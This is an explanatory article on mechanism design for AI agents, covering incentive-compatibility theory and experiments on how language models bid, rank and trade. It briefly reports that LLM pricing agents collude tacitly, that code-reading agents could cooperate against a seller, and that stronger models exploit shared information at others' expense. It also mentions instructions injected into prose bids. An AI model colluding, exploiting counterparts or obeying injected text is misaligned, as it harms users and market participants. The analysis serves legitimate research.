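# Secure and automated mechanism design for AI agents

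## Mechanisms, private information and truthful reporting

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to choose rules for participants who know things the rule-maker does not. For example, a seller at an auction does not know what the item is worth to each bidder, and a city assigning pupils to schools does not know which schools families prefer. The seller and the city have to ask, but people have a reason to answer untruthfully because their answers affect what they get. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns these answers into an outcome and, where money changes hands, payments. The *designer* chooses the rules, and the *operator* carries them out.

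Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces mechanism design to the papers that the economist Leonid Hurwicz published between 1960 and 1973, and dates most of the classical theorems to the 1960s and 1970s. Those theorems were developed with human bidders and voters in mind, but the participants are increasingly *AI agents*, software that bids, negotiates or votes on behalf of a *user*. Secure mechanism design here means the study of whether the classical guarantees still hold when the participants are AI agents. Automated mechanism design uses computers to find a mechanism's rules, and it starts from the same basic definitions.

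### Types, payments and three inequalities

A participant's *type* is its private information. In the simplest case the type of participant i is a list of what each possible outcome a is worth to it in money, written vᵢ(a). The types of everyone else together are v₋ᵢ. In a *direct* mechanism each participant reports a type, a rule f picks the outcome from the reports, and a second rule sets the payment pᵢ that participant i makes. Its utility is *quasilinear*, which means value minus payment:

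uᵢ = vᵢ(a) − pᵢ

This formula assumes that an extra euro matters equally to the participant whatever the outcome, that no budget limit binds, and that nobody cares what the others pay.

Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, a textbook chapter, builds the standard guarantees on this base. A mechanism is *strategyproof* if reporting one's true type is at least as good as any other report, whatever the others report. For every participant i, every true type vᵢ, every false report v′ᵢ and every v₋ᵢ:

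vᵢ(f(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(f(v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ)

The left side is the utility from telling the truth and the right side is the utility from misreporting, both calculated using the participant's true type. If the inequality doesn't always hold, a participant's *regret* is the most it could gain by misreporting. Economists also call strategyproof mechanisms dominant-strategy incentive compatible.

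*Bayesian incentive compatible* is a weaker property. The same inequality has to hold only on average, where the average runs over the others' types according to a known probability distribution and the others report truthfully:

E[vᵢ(f(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[vᵢ(f(v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ)]

A mechanism is *individually rational* if a truthful participant never does worse by taking part than by staying out. If staying out is worth zero, the condition is vᵢ(f(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ≥ 0.

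Under a strategyproof mechanism, reporting honestly is a participant's best strategy whatever the others report, even if they lie, make mistakes or bid at random. A Bayesian guarantee applies only if the others' reports follow the assumed distribution.

### One item, three bidders

Suppose three participants want one item, worth 10 to A, 7 to B and 4 to C. Each submits a sealed bid, the highest bid wins, and the winner pays the *second*-highest bid. William Vickrey analysed this auction in 1961. If all three bid their true values, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3, while B and C gain nothing.

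No bidder can do better by lying. A wins at a price of 7 with any bid above 7, and if it bids below 7, it loses the item and the gain of 3. B can win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 for an item it values at 7. C would also have to bid above 10 to win, and would pay 10 for an item it values at 4.

That result covers only these particular bids, but strategyproofness is a claim about all bids. Let p be the highest bid among B's rivals. B's own bid does not affect p and only determines whether B buys the item at that price. B wants to buy exactly when p is below 7, and a bid of 7 always achieves this. The table gives B's utility from a low bid, a truthful bid and a high bid.

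| Highest rival bid | B bids 5 | B bids 7 (the truth) | B bids 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Aldridge (2026) observes in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that bidding below one's true value can only lose profitable trades, and overbidding can only win unprofitable ones. However, a false bid often earns the same payoff as a truthful one, which allows equilibria in which the wrong participant wins.

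The same logic applies to every strategyproof mechanism with payments. Nisan proves that a mechanism is strategyproof exactly when it works like a *menu*: each participant faces a list of outcomes with prices that do not depend on its own report, and receives the outcome with the highest value to it net of price. If two reports led to the same outcome at different prices, a participant would always send the cheaper one. If a participant's report did not get it the best option on its menu, it would send a report that did. In the auction, B's menu is the item at price p or nothing at price zero.

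In a *first-price* auction, the winner instead pays its own bid. If A bids truthfully, it pays 10 for an item worth 10 and gains nothing. If A knew that B would bid 7, it could bid 7.01 and gain 2.99. But A does not know B's bid, so it has to guess, and B has to guess A's bid too.

Nisan works through the simplest case, in which Alice and Bob each have a value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose Bob bids half his value. If Alice has value a and bids x, with x no more than 1/2, she wins whenever Bob's value is below 2x, which happens with probability 2x. Her expected gain is 2x(a − x), which is largest at x = a/2. So each bidder's best reply is to bid half their value when the other does, and the two strategies form an equilibrium. The participant with the higher value still wins, and the seller's average revenue is 1/3, the same as in the second-price auction.

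Whether "bid half" is good advice depends on how the other bidder behaves. If Bob always bids 0.1 and Alice's value is 0.8, she should bid just above 0.1, not 0.4. An AI agent in a first-price auction therefore has a strong incentive to model its rivals, probe them and predict their bids, though it would gain nothing from doing so in a one-off second-price auction.

### Charging for the harm to others

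The second-price idea extends well beyond single items. In the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism* the operator picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. It then charges each participant the loss that its presence causes the others:

pᵢ = (the most the others could have had without i) − (what the others have in the chosen outcome)

In the auction above, B would have had 7 without A and has nothing with A, so A pays 7.

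A second example has two items. A values the pair at 10 but has no use for either item alone. B wants only the first item, which it values at 7, and C wants only the second, which it values at 4. Giving the items to B and C produces a total value of 11, so they win. Without B, A would get the pair and the others' total value would be 10, rather than the 4 that C gets when B is present. B pays the difference, 6. By the same reasoning, C pays 10 − 7 = 3. B and C each gain 1, and A pays nothing.

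This mechanism is strategyproof because no participant can gain by misreporting. Participant i's utility is its own value for the chosen outcome, plus the others' reported values for it, minus a term that does not depend on i's report. When i reports truthfully, the operator chooses the outcome that maximises the sum of the first two parts, so a false report cannot increase i's utility and may reduce it. If no participant has a negative value for any outcome, the mechanism is also individually rational.

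One drawback of VCG is that the outcome with the highest total value can be very hard to compute when there are many items. Another is that the payments may not balance. Suppose a seller values an item at 4 and a buyer values it at 7. The VCG version of this trade that Nisan describes charges the buyer 4 and pays the seller 7, so an outside party must provide a subsidy of 3. Aldridge restates a theorem, proved by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite in 1983, that if the buyer's and seller's private values are independent and their ranges overlap, no mechanism can be efficient, Bayesian incentive compatible, individually rational and free of subsidy all at once.

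### Why designers can restrict themselves to truthful mechanisms

Under the *revelation principle*, if a mechanism produces certain outcomes when participants follow dominant strategies, some strategyproof direct mechanism produces the same outcomes with the same payments. Designers therefore can't achieve more in dominant strategies by adding rounds or by using a mechanism in which everybody lies in a predictable way.

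To prove this, let sᵢ(vᵢ) be the action that participant i takes in the original mechanism when its type is vᵢ. In the new mechanism, participants report their types, and the operator plays the corresponding actions in the original mechanism. If a participant with type vᵢ reports v′ᵢ, the operator plays sᵢ(v′ᵢ) on its behalf. The participant could already have chosen that action in the original mechanism, where sᵢ(vᵢ) was at least as good, so it gains nothing from the false report.

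The same argument covers Bayesian equilibria if we compare average payoffs instead of certain ones. Alice and Bob's first-price auction becomes the rule "the bidder with the highest report wins and pays half of that report". Under this rule, reporting truthfully is best on average for each bidder, provided the other bidder is also truthful and the assumed distribution of values is correct.

The designer can therefore consider only truthful direct mechanisms and treat the inequalities above as constraints, which makes a search by computer feasible. If no truthful direct mechanism reaches a goal, no other mechanism reaches it in equilibrium either. However, the principle only establishes what is achievable, and a direct mechanism may not be the best choice in practice. Nisan points out that mechanisms with several rounds can require far less communication and computation. A direct mechanism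 also moves all the strategic work to the operator, who must know everyone's strategy and holds everyone's private information.

### What no voting rule can do

The mechanisms described so far rely mainly on payments to encourage truthful reporting. Without payments, when participants only rank the outcomes, strategic voting becomes a problem. For example, a voter who prefers a to b and b to c, and who knows that a has no chance of winning, does better to vote for b.

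The *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* applies to deterministic rules that can select any of three or more outcomes, when participants may hold any ranking of those outcomes. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed participant always gets its favourite outcome. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the theorem from a broader result that covers games of every form, not just ballots. If chance plays no part in a game, only trivial rules give every player a dominant strategy regardless of what the players want.

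Nisan proves the theorem by turning the voting rule into a ranking of all the outcomes. The ranking places a above b if the rule selects a when both are moved to the top of everyone's list. If the rule is strategyproof, the ranking respects unanimous preferences, and its order of a and b depends only on how participants rank those two. Kenneth Arrow had already shown that with three or more outcomes, only a dictatorship has both properties.

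So if a group of AI agents must choose among three plans, with no payments, no dictator and no limit on what they may prefer, then under any decision rule there is some combination of rankings where one of them gains by lying. Truthful reporting is possible when some of these conditions are relaxed. With two options, majority vote is strategyproof. If the options lie along a line and each agent likes them less the further they are from its favourite point, choosing the median of the reported favourites is also strategyproof. Payments help too, because everyone prefers to pay less, so preferences over outcomes and payments together are not arbitrary. But if there are three or more outcomes and agents' values for them are unrestricted, a theorem of Kevin Roberts, which Nisan also presents, shows that only weighted variants of VCG are strategyproof.

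The theorem does not cover how hard it is to find a profitable lie, a question researchers have studied since the late 1980s. This difficulty may offer some protection when the voters are human, but it is unreliable protection against software that can try thousands of false rankings before submitting one.

### What the guarantees take for granted

Every inequality above compares two reports by one participant while everything else stays fixed. A good deal hides in that comparison.

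First, the definition assumes that the index i stands for a single entity. If B and C in the two-item example are accounts belonging to one user, and each reports 10, the pair beats A by 20 to 10, each account owes 10 − 10 = 0, and the user gets both items for free. VCG is still formally strategyproof, because the definition covers only changes to a single report, and here the user changed two together. Extra identities are somewhat hard for people to maintain, whereas software is easy to copy. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents lack the identity and registration systems on which markets between people and firms depend.

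The guarantee also assumes that each participant acts alone, because the arithmetic is the same if B and C belong to different users but coordinate. But Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level. Language models that set prices do the same without being instructed to collude. Novikov argues that classical notions of coalition-proofness do not capture this collusion, because it emerges from the learning process without communication between the agents.

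Participants in a strategyproof mechanism may not realize that truthful reporting is their best strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) put language-model agents into a sealed-bid VCG auction and found that truthfulness depended on the model, although truthful bidding was the best strategy for all of them. A market can still be efficient when its participants don't understand it. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment in which simulated traders bid at random, subject only to a ban on loss-making trades, and came close to the efficiency of human traders. But that result is about the market as a whole, and an individual user can still lose money if their agent overbids.

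Standard models also assume that the designer knows what participants can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, the designer knows neither what an AI agent wants nor which actions it can carry out, and the agent acts as well as reports. The agent can conceal an ability but cannot fake one it lacks. The mechanism must therefore induce obedience as well as honest reporting, because an agent might tell the truth and then disobey, or both lie and disobey.

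The model also restricts each bid to a number or a list of numbers. If AI agents negotiate in prose, or if the operator uses a language model to read the reports, a message can contain text that the reader treats as an instruction, such as an order to disregard the other bids. The inequalities do not cover such a message, because they apply only to the reports that the model allows.

Holding the others' reports fixed also assumes that no agent can commit in advance to reacting to another's report. AI agents might be able to read one another's source code and base their actions on it. Hadfield and Koh cite 2004 work by Moshe Tennenholtz in which such programs sustain cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player would ordinarily do best to defect. Bidders could use similar code to cooperate at the seller's expense. Suppose that B's published code bids 7 against a rival whose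 code bids 10, but bids 0 against a rival whose code bids 8. In the single-item auction, A can then report 8 and pay C's bid of 4 instead of 7, so truthful reporting is no longer its best strategy.

Finally, A has to trust the operator, because A pays 7 only if the operator reports the second-highest bid honestly. An operator that can read the sealed bids could invent a bid of 9.99, and A could not tell. An AI agent that makes thousands of small purchases gives such an operator thousands of chances to cheat, and its user is unlikely to check the second price each time.

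## Why agents may not play the truthful strategy

In a strategyproof mechanism, telling the truth is a best reply to anything the other participants do. But other replies may be equally good, and a participant may not recognise that the truth is a best reply. Economists have defined a stronger condition to address each problem. *Secure implementation* rules out equilibria in which participants lie without harming themselves and the wrong outcome results. *Obvious strategyproofness* requires that participants can see that telling the truth is safe without working through their rivals' possible reports. Most evidence on AI agents so far concerns whether they recognise the truthful strategy.

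### Equilibria in which the wrong bidder wins

In a second-price auction with two bidders, suppose A values the item at 10 but bids 0, while B values it at 7 but bids 12. B wins, pays A's bid of 0 and gains 7. No other bid would earn B more, because B already pays nothing. A could win only by bidding above 12, and would then pay 12 for an item it values at 10. Neither bidder can gain by changing its bid alone, so the two bids form a *Nash equilibrium*. The item goes to the bidder who values it less, and the seller receives 0 instead of the 7 it would receive if both bid truthfully.

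A bid of 0 never does better for A than the truthful bid of 10, and it does worse whenever B bids below 10. But if A's agent is confident that B will bid 12, it expects the two bids to do equally well. An agent that predicts its rival's bid and computes a best reply to that prediction then has no reason to prefer the truthful bid.

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, set out what it takes to get rid of such equilibria. A mechanism securely implements a goal if, whatever the true types are, some equilibrium in dominant strategies produces the desired outcome and every Nash equilibrium produces it too. They prove that this is possible exactly when the desired rule is strategyproof and has the *rectangular property*. Let f(v) be the outcome, payments included, that should result from the true types v, and let v′ be a set of false reports. The property requires that

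if uᵢ(f(v′ᵢ, v′₋ᵢ)) = uᵢ(f(vᵢ, v′₋ᵢ)) for every participant i, then f(v′) = f(v)

Suppose everyone lies, and each participant would do exactly as well by telling the truth while the others kept lying. Then the lies together must lead to the same outcome as if everyone had told the truth.

To prove this, suppose the lies form a Nash equilibrium. Then no participant gains by switching to the truth, and by strategyproofness none loses. Everyone is therefore indifferent, and the rectangular property guarantees the right outcome. Conversely, suppose everyone is indifferent between lying and telling the truth while the others lie. Telling the truth is a best reply by strategyproofness, so each lie is also a best reply. The lies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, and secure implementation requires them to produce the right outcome.

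The auction fails this test. If B bids 12, A gets nothing whether it bids 0 or its true value of 10. If A bids 0, B gains 7 whether it bids 12 or its true value of 7. Neither agent would gain by switching to its true bid, but the false bids give the item to B for free, while the true bids give it to A for 7. A different auction format cannot fix this, because Saijo and colleagues show that if any mechanism securely implements a goal, the direct mechanism does too, and here the direct mechanism is this same sealed-bid auction.

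The problem in the auction arises because the item is indivisible, so A can change its bid over a wide range without affecting what it gets. When the decision can vary continuously, secure implementation is often possible. Suppose two participants must choose the level y of a shared service that costs nothing to provide, and a participant whose favourite level is θ suffers a loss of (y − θ)². The operator chooses the average of the two reported favourites, which minimises the total loss calculated from the reports. It then charges each participant the other's loss, also calculated from the other's report. This payment rule belongs to the same family as VCG.

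If the participants' favourite levels are 4 and 10 and both report truthfully, the level is set at 7. The first participant suffers a loss of 9 and pays 9, for a total of 18. If it reports 2 instead, the level falls to 6. Its loss falls to 4, but its payment rises to 16, for a total of 20. Whatever the other participant reports, only the true report minimises this total, so truthful reporting is the only equilibrium.

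Saijo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also show that, with suitable payments, designers can securely implement the efficient division of a divisible good, provided it is never efficient to give all of it to one participant. Without that condition, there are again bad equilibria in which one participant exaggerates and takes everything while the others report almost nothing.

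Other settings are less favourable to secure implementation. The median rule is strategyproof when the options lie along a line, but if three voters with favourites 2, 5 and 8 all report 9, the median is 9 and no voter can change it alone, so none gains by switching to a truthful report. In that setting, without payments, every securely implementable rule is either dictatorial or inefficient. For indivisible public projects with payments, some non-dictatorial rules are securely implementable, but none of them maximises total value.

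Where secure implementation is achievable, designers also do not need to know participants' beliefs. Saijo and colleagues show that the same two conditions guarantee the right outcome in every Bayesian equilibrium, whatever participants believe about one another's types. This is useful when the participants are AI agents, since a designer can hardly know what a trained model expects of its rivals.

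The theory leaves open whether extra equilibria affect what participants do. In *Secure implementation experiments*, Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006) tested this by having human subjects play two strategyproof mechanisms, one with many Nash equilibria and one with only one. Subjects played their dominant strategies more often in the mechanism with one equilibrium. None of the language model experiments described below repeats that comparison.

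### Making the truth easy to recognise

To see that a sealed bid of 7 is best for B, one has to compare it with every alternative for each combination of bids that rivals might make. In 2017, Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard that does not require this case-by-case comparison. A mechanism is *obviously strategyproof* if, at each point where a participant could first depart from the truthful strategy, the worst result of staying with it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

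The sealed-bid auction does not meet this standard. If B bids 7, the worst result is that B loses and gets 0. If B bids 12, the best result is that the rivals bid 0 and B gains 7. A truthful bid would also gain 7 if the rivals bid 0, but B can notice this only by comparing the two bids case by case, which Li's standard does not require.

An *ascending clock* auction reaches the same result by raising the price in small steps. At each step, every bidder decides whether to stay or leave. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. The truthful strategy is to stay until the price reaches one's value. Bidder B, whose value is 7, gets 0 by leaving at any point. At a price of 5, B can do no worse than that by staying until 7, and at a price of 8, B can do no better by staying, because any win would cost at least 8.

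The clock does not remove the bad equilibrium, however, because A can still leave at once if it expects B to stay until 12. The shared-service mechanism is secure but not obviously strategyproof, so a designer who worries about both problems has to check for each. In that mechanism, a participant with favourite 4 who tells the truth bears a total of 18 if the other reports 10, but one who falsely reports 2 bears only 2 if the other reports 4.

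Obvious strategyproofness is also unavailable for some important mechanisms, such as *deferred acceptance*, the standard procedure for assigning students to schools. Students first apply to their favourite school. Each school provisionally holds the highest-priority applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until there are no more rejections. The resulting match is *stable*, meaning that no student and school would both prefer each other to what they have. Truthful ranking is still a dominant strategy for the students.

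But Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that no obviously strategyproof version exists for arbitrary school priorities. One does exist if the priorities are acyclic, for instance if four one-seat schools all rank students A and B above C and D. The operator can then ask a student at the top of a school's list whether that school is their favourite among those remaining. A student who says yes gets the seat immediately, and one who truthfully says no cannot end up anywhere worse.

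### How language models bid

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether these ideas help language models. They used four models from 2024 and early 2025, chosen because they could follow the task but still made mistakes. Three bidders competed for an item, each with a random private value between $0 and $49. In the clock auction, the price rose in 50-cent steps and bidders were not told when rivals left, so they got no extra information. The table shows the average gap between bid and value in dollars, using the exit price as the bid in the clock auction.

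| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

On average, all four models bid below their true values in the sealed auction. All four bid closer to those values in the clock auction, though Gemini moved only slightly closer.

Unlike GPT-4o, people tend to overbid. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, last revised September 2026) cites a 1993 experiment in which 67% of bids in second-price auctions were above the bidder's value and only 6% were below it. Among GPT-4o's untruthful bids, 81% were too low. Both people and GPT-4o make smaller errors with an openly visible clock than in a sealed auction. In a setting where bidders' values are correlated, the average error falls from about 9% of a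 typical truthful bid to 4% for people, and from 11% to 1% for GPT-4o. The human error figures are reconstructed from published summary statistics, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

The short plans that models wrote before each bid in Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggest why they bid too low. Most often, they planned to bid just under their value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense in a first-price auction, but GPT-4o did it under every payment rule. On average, it bid 82% of its value in first-price auctions and 88% in both second-price and third-price auctions. With three bidders, the theoretical bids are 67%, 100% and 200% of value, respectively. The models were applying a general habit about auctions, and strategyproofness had little influence on their bids.

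The researchers then kept the sealed-bid format and changed only the prompt. They added a *payoff tree*, which listed the two outcomes (win and pay the second-highest bid, or lose and pay nothing) and stated that the bid determines which one occurs but not the price. This cut the average absolute error from $3.20 to $1.29. A plain statement of the same safety property cut it to $1.95. Both improvements appeared in all four models, but neither is significant at the 5% level after a correction for all twenty prompts the researchers tried.

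Encouraging the models to think harder about strategy was less successful. When a prompt asked bidders what they expected the others to do, the average error rose from 3.16 to 3.93 dollars. Another prompt told them to consider the worst case for each bid, which raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2% to 43% but barely changed the bids. The models' bids had improved after they read the safety statement, yet none of the 600 plans they wrote after reading it repeated its point. Users who want to know whether an agent bids truthfully should check its bids rather than rely on its explanations.

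### How language models rank schools

Zhu and colleagues ran parallel tests on deferred acceptance with four students and four one-seat schools. When the models had to submit a complete ranking, they put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order on average, ranging from 1% for GPT-4o to 8% for Gemini. A payoff tree reduced the average to 1.7%, and telling the models that a rejection only moves a student on to the next choice reduced it to 0.2%. Asking the models to think one step ahead raised it to 7.8%, with most of the increase coming from GPT-4o and Gemma.

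They also tested the obviously strategyproof version, which uses a sequence of yes-or-no questions. They know of no earlier experiment on it with people or models. Gemini and GPT-4o made no errors in 179 and 188 decisions, and Gemma made 3 in 210. Claude made 16 in 194, mostly by turning down its favourite school, which shows that an agent can get an "obvious" choice wrong. These error rates are per decision and can't be compared with error rates per pair of schools, so the experiment doesn't show that the questions produced fewer mistakes.

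*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared five mechanisms using two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off. Five agents submitted rankings of five possible partners, in 100 trials for each combination of model, mechanism, preferences and story. Every agent knew all the others' preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find.

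Two of the mechanisms are not strategyproof. The *Boston mechanism* resembles deferred acceptance, except that every acceptance is final. Suppose a student likes school x best and y second, but is unlikely to get x. By the time x rejects the student, y may be full, so the student does better by ranking y first. *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* removes priority claims that block other students without helping the student who holds them. It gives students better matches overall, but they can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences.

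*Random serial dictatorship* and *top trading cycles* are strategyproof for the side that submits rankings. In the first, participants choose in a random order, and in the second, they trade the priorities they hold.

| Mechanism | Strategyproof for those submitting rankings? | Truthful language models | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
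| Top trading cycles | Yes | mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Boston | No | much lower than the rest | misreporting widespread |

The comparison with people is most direct for the two kinds of deferred acceptance, because Hoshino and colleagues reused instructions and preferences from a human experiment. The other human figures come from studies with different instructions.

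The agents often misreported under the Boston mechanism, and those that did tended to get better partners than they would have if every agent had been honest. Lying frequently backfired under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, even when the preferences made a profitable lie possible. The agents either misunderstood the more complicated rules or overthought their strategy, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

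Truth-telling is a dominant strategy under top trading cycles, yet Gemini was less truthful there than under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, where truth-telling is not a dominant strategy. In some trials where the prompt described a labour market, fewer than half of the outcomes were efficient. Overall, the average truth-telling rate was 58% when the prompt described job seekers and companies, and 62% when it described schools or nurseries, although the rules were identical.

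Even so, using a mechanism worked better than letting the agents negotiate freely. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of trials in every condition, compared with at most 60% when the operator paired agents at random to negotiate.

### What happens when agents know one another's values

In a strategyproof mechanism, learning a rival's value gives a participant no reason to change its report. In other mechanisms, this knowledge can greatly benefit one participant and harm the group. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on ten recent models, each playing against copies of itself.

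One of their settings was a *double auction* with three buyers and three sellers, each wanting to trade one unit. They all submitted prices simultaneously. The operator matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest ask, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices, and trading stopped at the first pair whose bid was below its ask.

This auction is not strategyproof, because a trader's own report affects the price. Suppose an item is worth 10 to a buyer and costs a seller 4. If both are honest, they trade at 7 and gain 3 each. A buyer who expects an ask of 4 can gain 6 by bidding 4, and a seller who expects a bid of 10 can gain 6 by asking for 10. If both do this, the bid is below the ask, so they don't trade and lose a combined gain of 6.

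Similarly, agents in the experiment realised less of the possible gains when they knew every buyer's exact value and every seller's exact cost than when they knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. The share realised fell from 94.6% to 64.1% for traders run by Claude Opus 5.5, from 97.4% to 62.1% for Grok 4.7, and from 98.9% to 91.0% for GPT-5.1. It fell by less than two percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.

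The matching stayed nearly perfect. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, more than 99% of the gains would have been available if every worthwhile pair had traded. The agents asked for too much and offered too little. They did worse with full disclosure both when copies of one model played together and in all six mixed pairings that Erdogan and colleagues tried.

A designer can't always solve this by switching to a strategyproof mechanism. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem shows that fully efficient trade can require a subsidy even between one buyer and one seller. A designer can also control what agents learn about each other, but secrecy can reduce the gains from trade. When two agents bartered ten kinds of goods, knowing each other's exact values raised the realised gains of nine of the ten models, because good swaps were hard to find without that information. In a related test, results were near-optimal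 when a mediator had full information and proposed a deal for both agents to accept or refuse. Agents negotiating directly on the same markets did better with only a ranking of each other's preferences.

### Does strategyproofness matter more as agents improve?

The auction results suggest that more capable agents bid closer to the truthful strategy. In Shah and colleagues' second-price auctions, the average error was 55% of a typical truthful bid for the small model Llama-3-8B, 9% for GPT-4o and 0.2% for GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model. Zhu and colleagues also tested a panel of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The panel's average error in the ordinary sealed-bid auction was only 3 cents, so there was almost no error for payoff trees and safety statements to reduce.

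These results depend on bidders knowing what the item is worth to them. Shah and colleagues also ran auctions in which the item had one common value that each bidder could only estimate. The winner tends to be whoever overestimated most, so a sensible bidder should allow for this. In these auctions, GPT-5-mini was off by 15% even under second-price rules, although that figure is based on only 30 bids.

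It is less clear whether a lack of strategyproofness becomes more harmful. GPT-5-mini's bids in first-price auctions were within 0.1% of the equilibrium. When similar bidders all play that equilibrium, neither efficiency nor average revenue falls, as in Alice and Bob's auction. The harm arises where an agent can gain while leaving others worse off, as happened under the Boston mechanism.

Erdogan and colleagues' simplest barter game, with two kinds of goods, provides some evidence that stronger models take more advantage of such openings. When agents learned each other's exact values instead of only a ranking, GPT-6 Sol's realised gains fell from 98% to 91% of the maximum, while those of the weaker GPT-6 Luna rose from 69% to 79%. Gains also fell for the stronger Claude and Grok models (Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) and rose for the weaker ones (Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3). Exact information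 helped the weaker models find better swaps, while the stronger models made more counteroffers that increased their own share and shrank the total.

But the pattern did not hold in bargaining over a single price, where full information made GPT-6 Sol's agreements more even and Grok 4.7's much less even. Ten models are also too few to separate the effect of capability from that of particular developers' habits.

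The efficiency-adjusted matching mechanism may be a better guide to what will change as agents improve. Its rules allow profitable lies, but the agents that Hoshino and colleagues tested were mostly truthful, and when they did lie, they often did it badly. The difficulty of manipulating the mechanism currently protects it, but this protection should weaken as agents get better at computing manipulations. A mechanism in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy does not depend on agents' limitations.

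Truthful bidding depends on agents reading the rules correctly, and even capable models can misread them badly. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the second-price rule as a menu. The prompt told bidders that they faced a "price to win" equal to the highest rival bid, and would pay it if their own bid was higher. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini continued to bid truthfully. Claude Sonnet 5 went from no error to an average error of $8.70, far worse than the older models did with the same wording. In many of its plans, it mistook the auction for a first-price auction and correctly derived the equilibrium for that.

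If users know that a mechanism is strategyproof and can state their own value, they can guard against that kind of mistake by having a short script, instead of the language model, submit the value as the bid. This doesn't work in a first-price auction or under the Boston mechanism, because the best report there depends on what the other participants do.

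## Learning agents and collusion

In online advertising and retail, the same AI agents interact thousands of times a day, and each adjusts its bids or prices based on earlier results. A bid therefore affects both the current outcome and what rivals learn, but strategyproofness covers only the current outcome. This gives some users a reason to mislead their own agents. It also allows agents to settle on bids or prices that harm the other side of the market, with or without an agreement.

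### When users mislead their own agents

An advertiser typically enters its value for a click into a website, and software then bids on its behalf. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, asked whether advertisers should enter their true value when that software is a *regret-minimising* algorithm. Regret has a different meaning here than in mechanism design, where it is the most a participant could gain by misreporting. A learning algorithm's regret after T rounds compares its earnings with hindsight:

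regret = (the most that any one fixed bid would have earned over the T rounds) − (what the agent earned)

The comparison holds the rivals' bids fixed. An algorithm minimises regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows. A common example is *multiplicative weights*, in which the agent starts with equal weight on every bid up to its declared value. Each round, it draws one bid at random, with probability proportional to the bid's weight. It then works out what every bid would have earned and shifts weight towards those that would have done well.

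Suppose two such agents compete in a long series of second-price auctions for users who honestly declare values of 1 and 0.5. The high-value agent soon learns that bids above 0.5 always win, while lower bids sometimes lose. Its rival's bid sets the price, so all bids above 0.5 earn the same, and the agent ends up bidding evenly across the range from 0.5 to 1. The low-value agent then earns zero whatever it bids, so its weights stop changing and its bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, the winner paid about 0.27 on average, instead of 0.5.

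This low price rewards exaggeration. A user with a value of 0.4 who faces a rival with a value of 0.5 never wins by being honest. If the user tells the agent the value is 1, the agent wins almost every time and pays about 0.27, a gain of about 0.13 per auction. The item then goes to the user who values it less. Larger exaggerations work even better, because an agent that hardly ever bids below 0.5 gives its rival few chances to discover that high bids can win.

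The gain depends on the rival also using a learning agent. If the rival's user instead ran a script that bid 0.5 every round, the exaggerating user would pay 0.5 for an item worth 0.4. Kolumbus and Nisan cite earlier work in which agents bid at random for a long initial phase and then did learn to bid truthfully.

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the high-value agent learns to lower its bid towards its rival's. If it bids below 0.5, the low-value agent can win at a profit, which pushes the bids back up. The price settles near 0.5, the second-highest value. The value a user declares then determines whether the agent wins but has almost no effect on the price, as with a sealed bid in a one-off second-price auction. The user with a value of 0.4 could still win by exaggerating, but would pay about 0.5. Declaring one's true value to one's own agent is therefore a dominant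 strategy, apart from a loss that vanishes in the long run.

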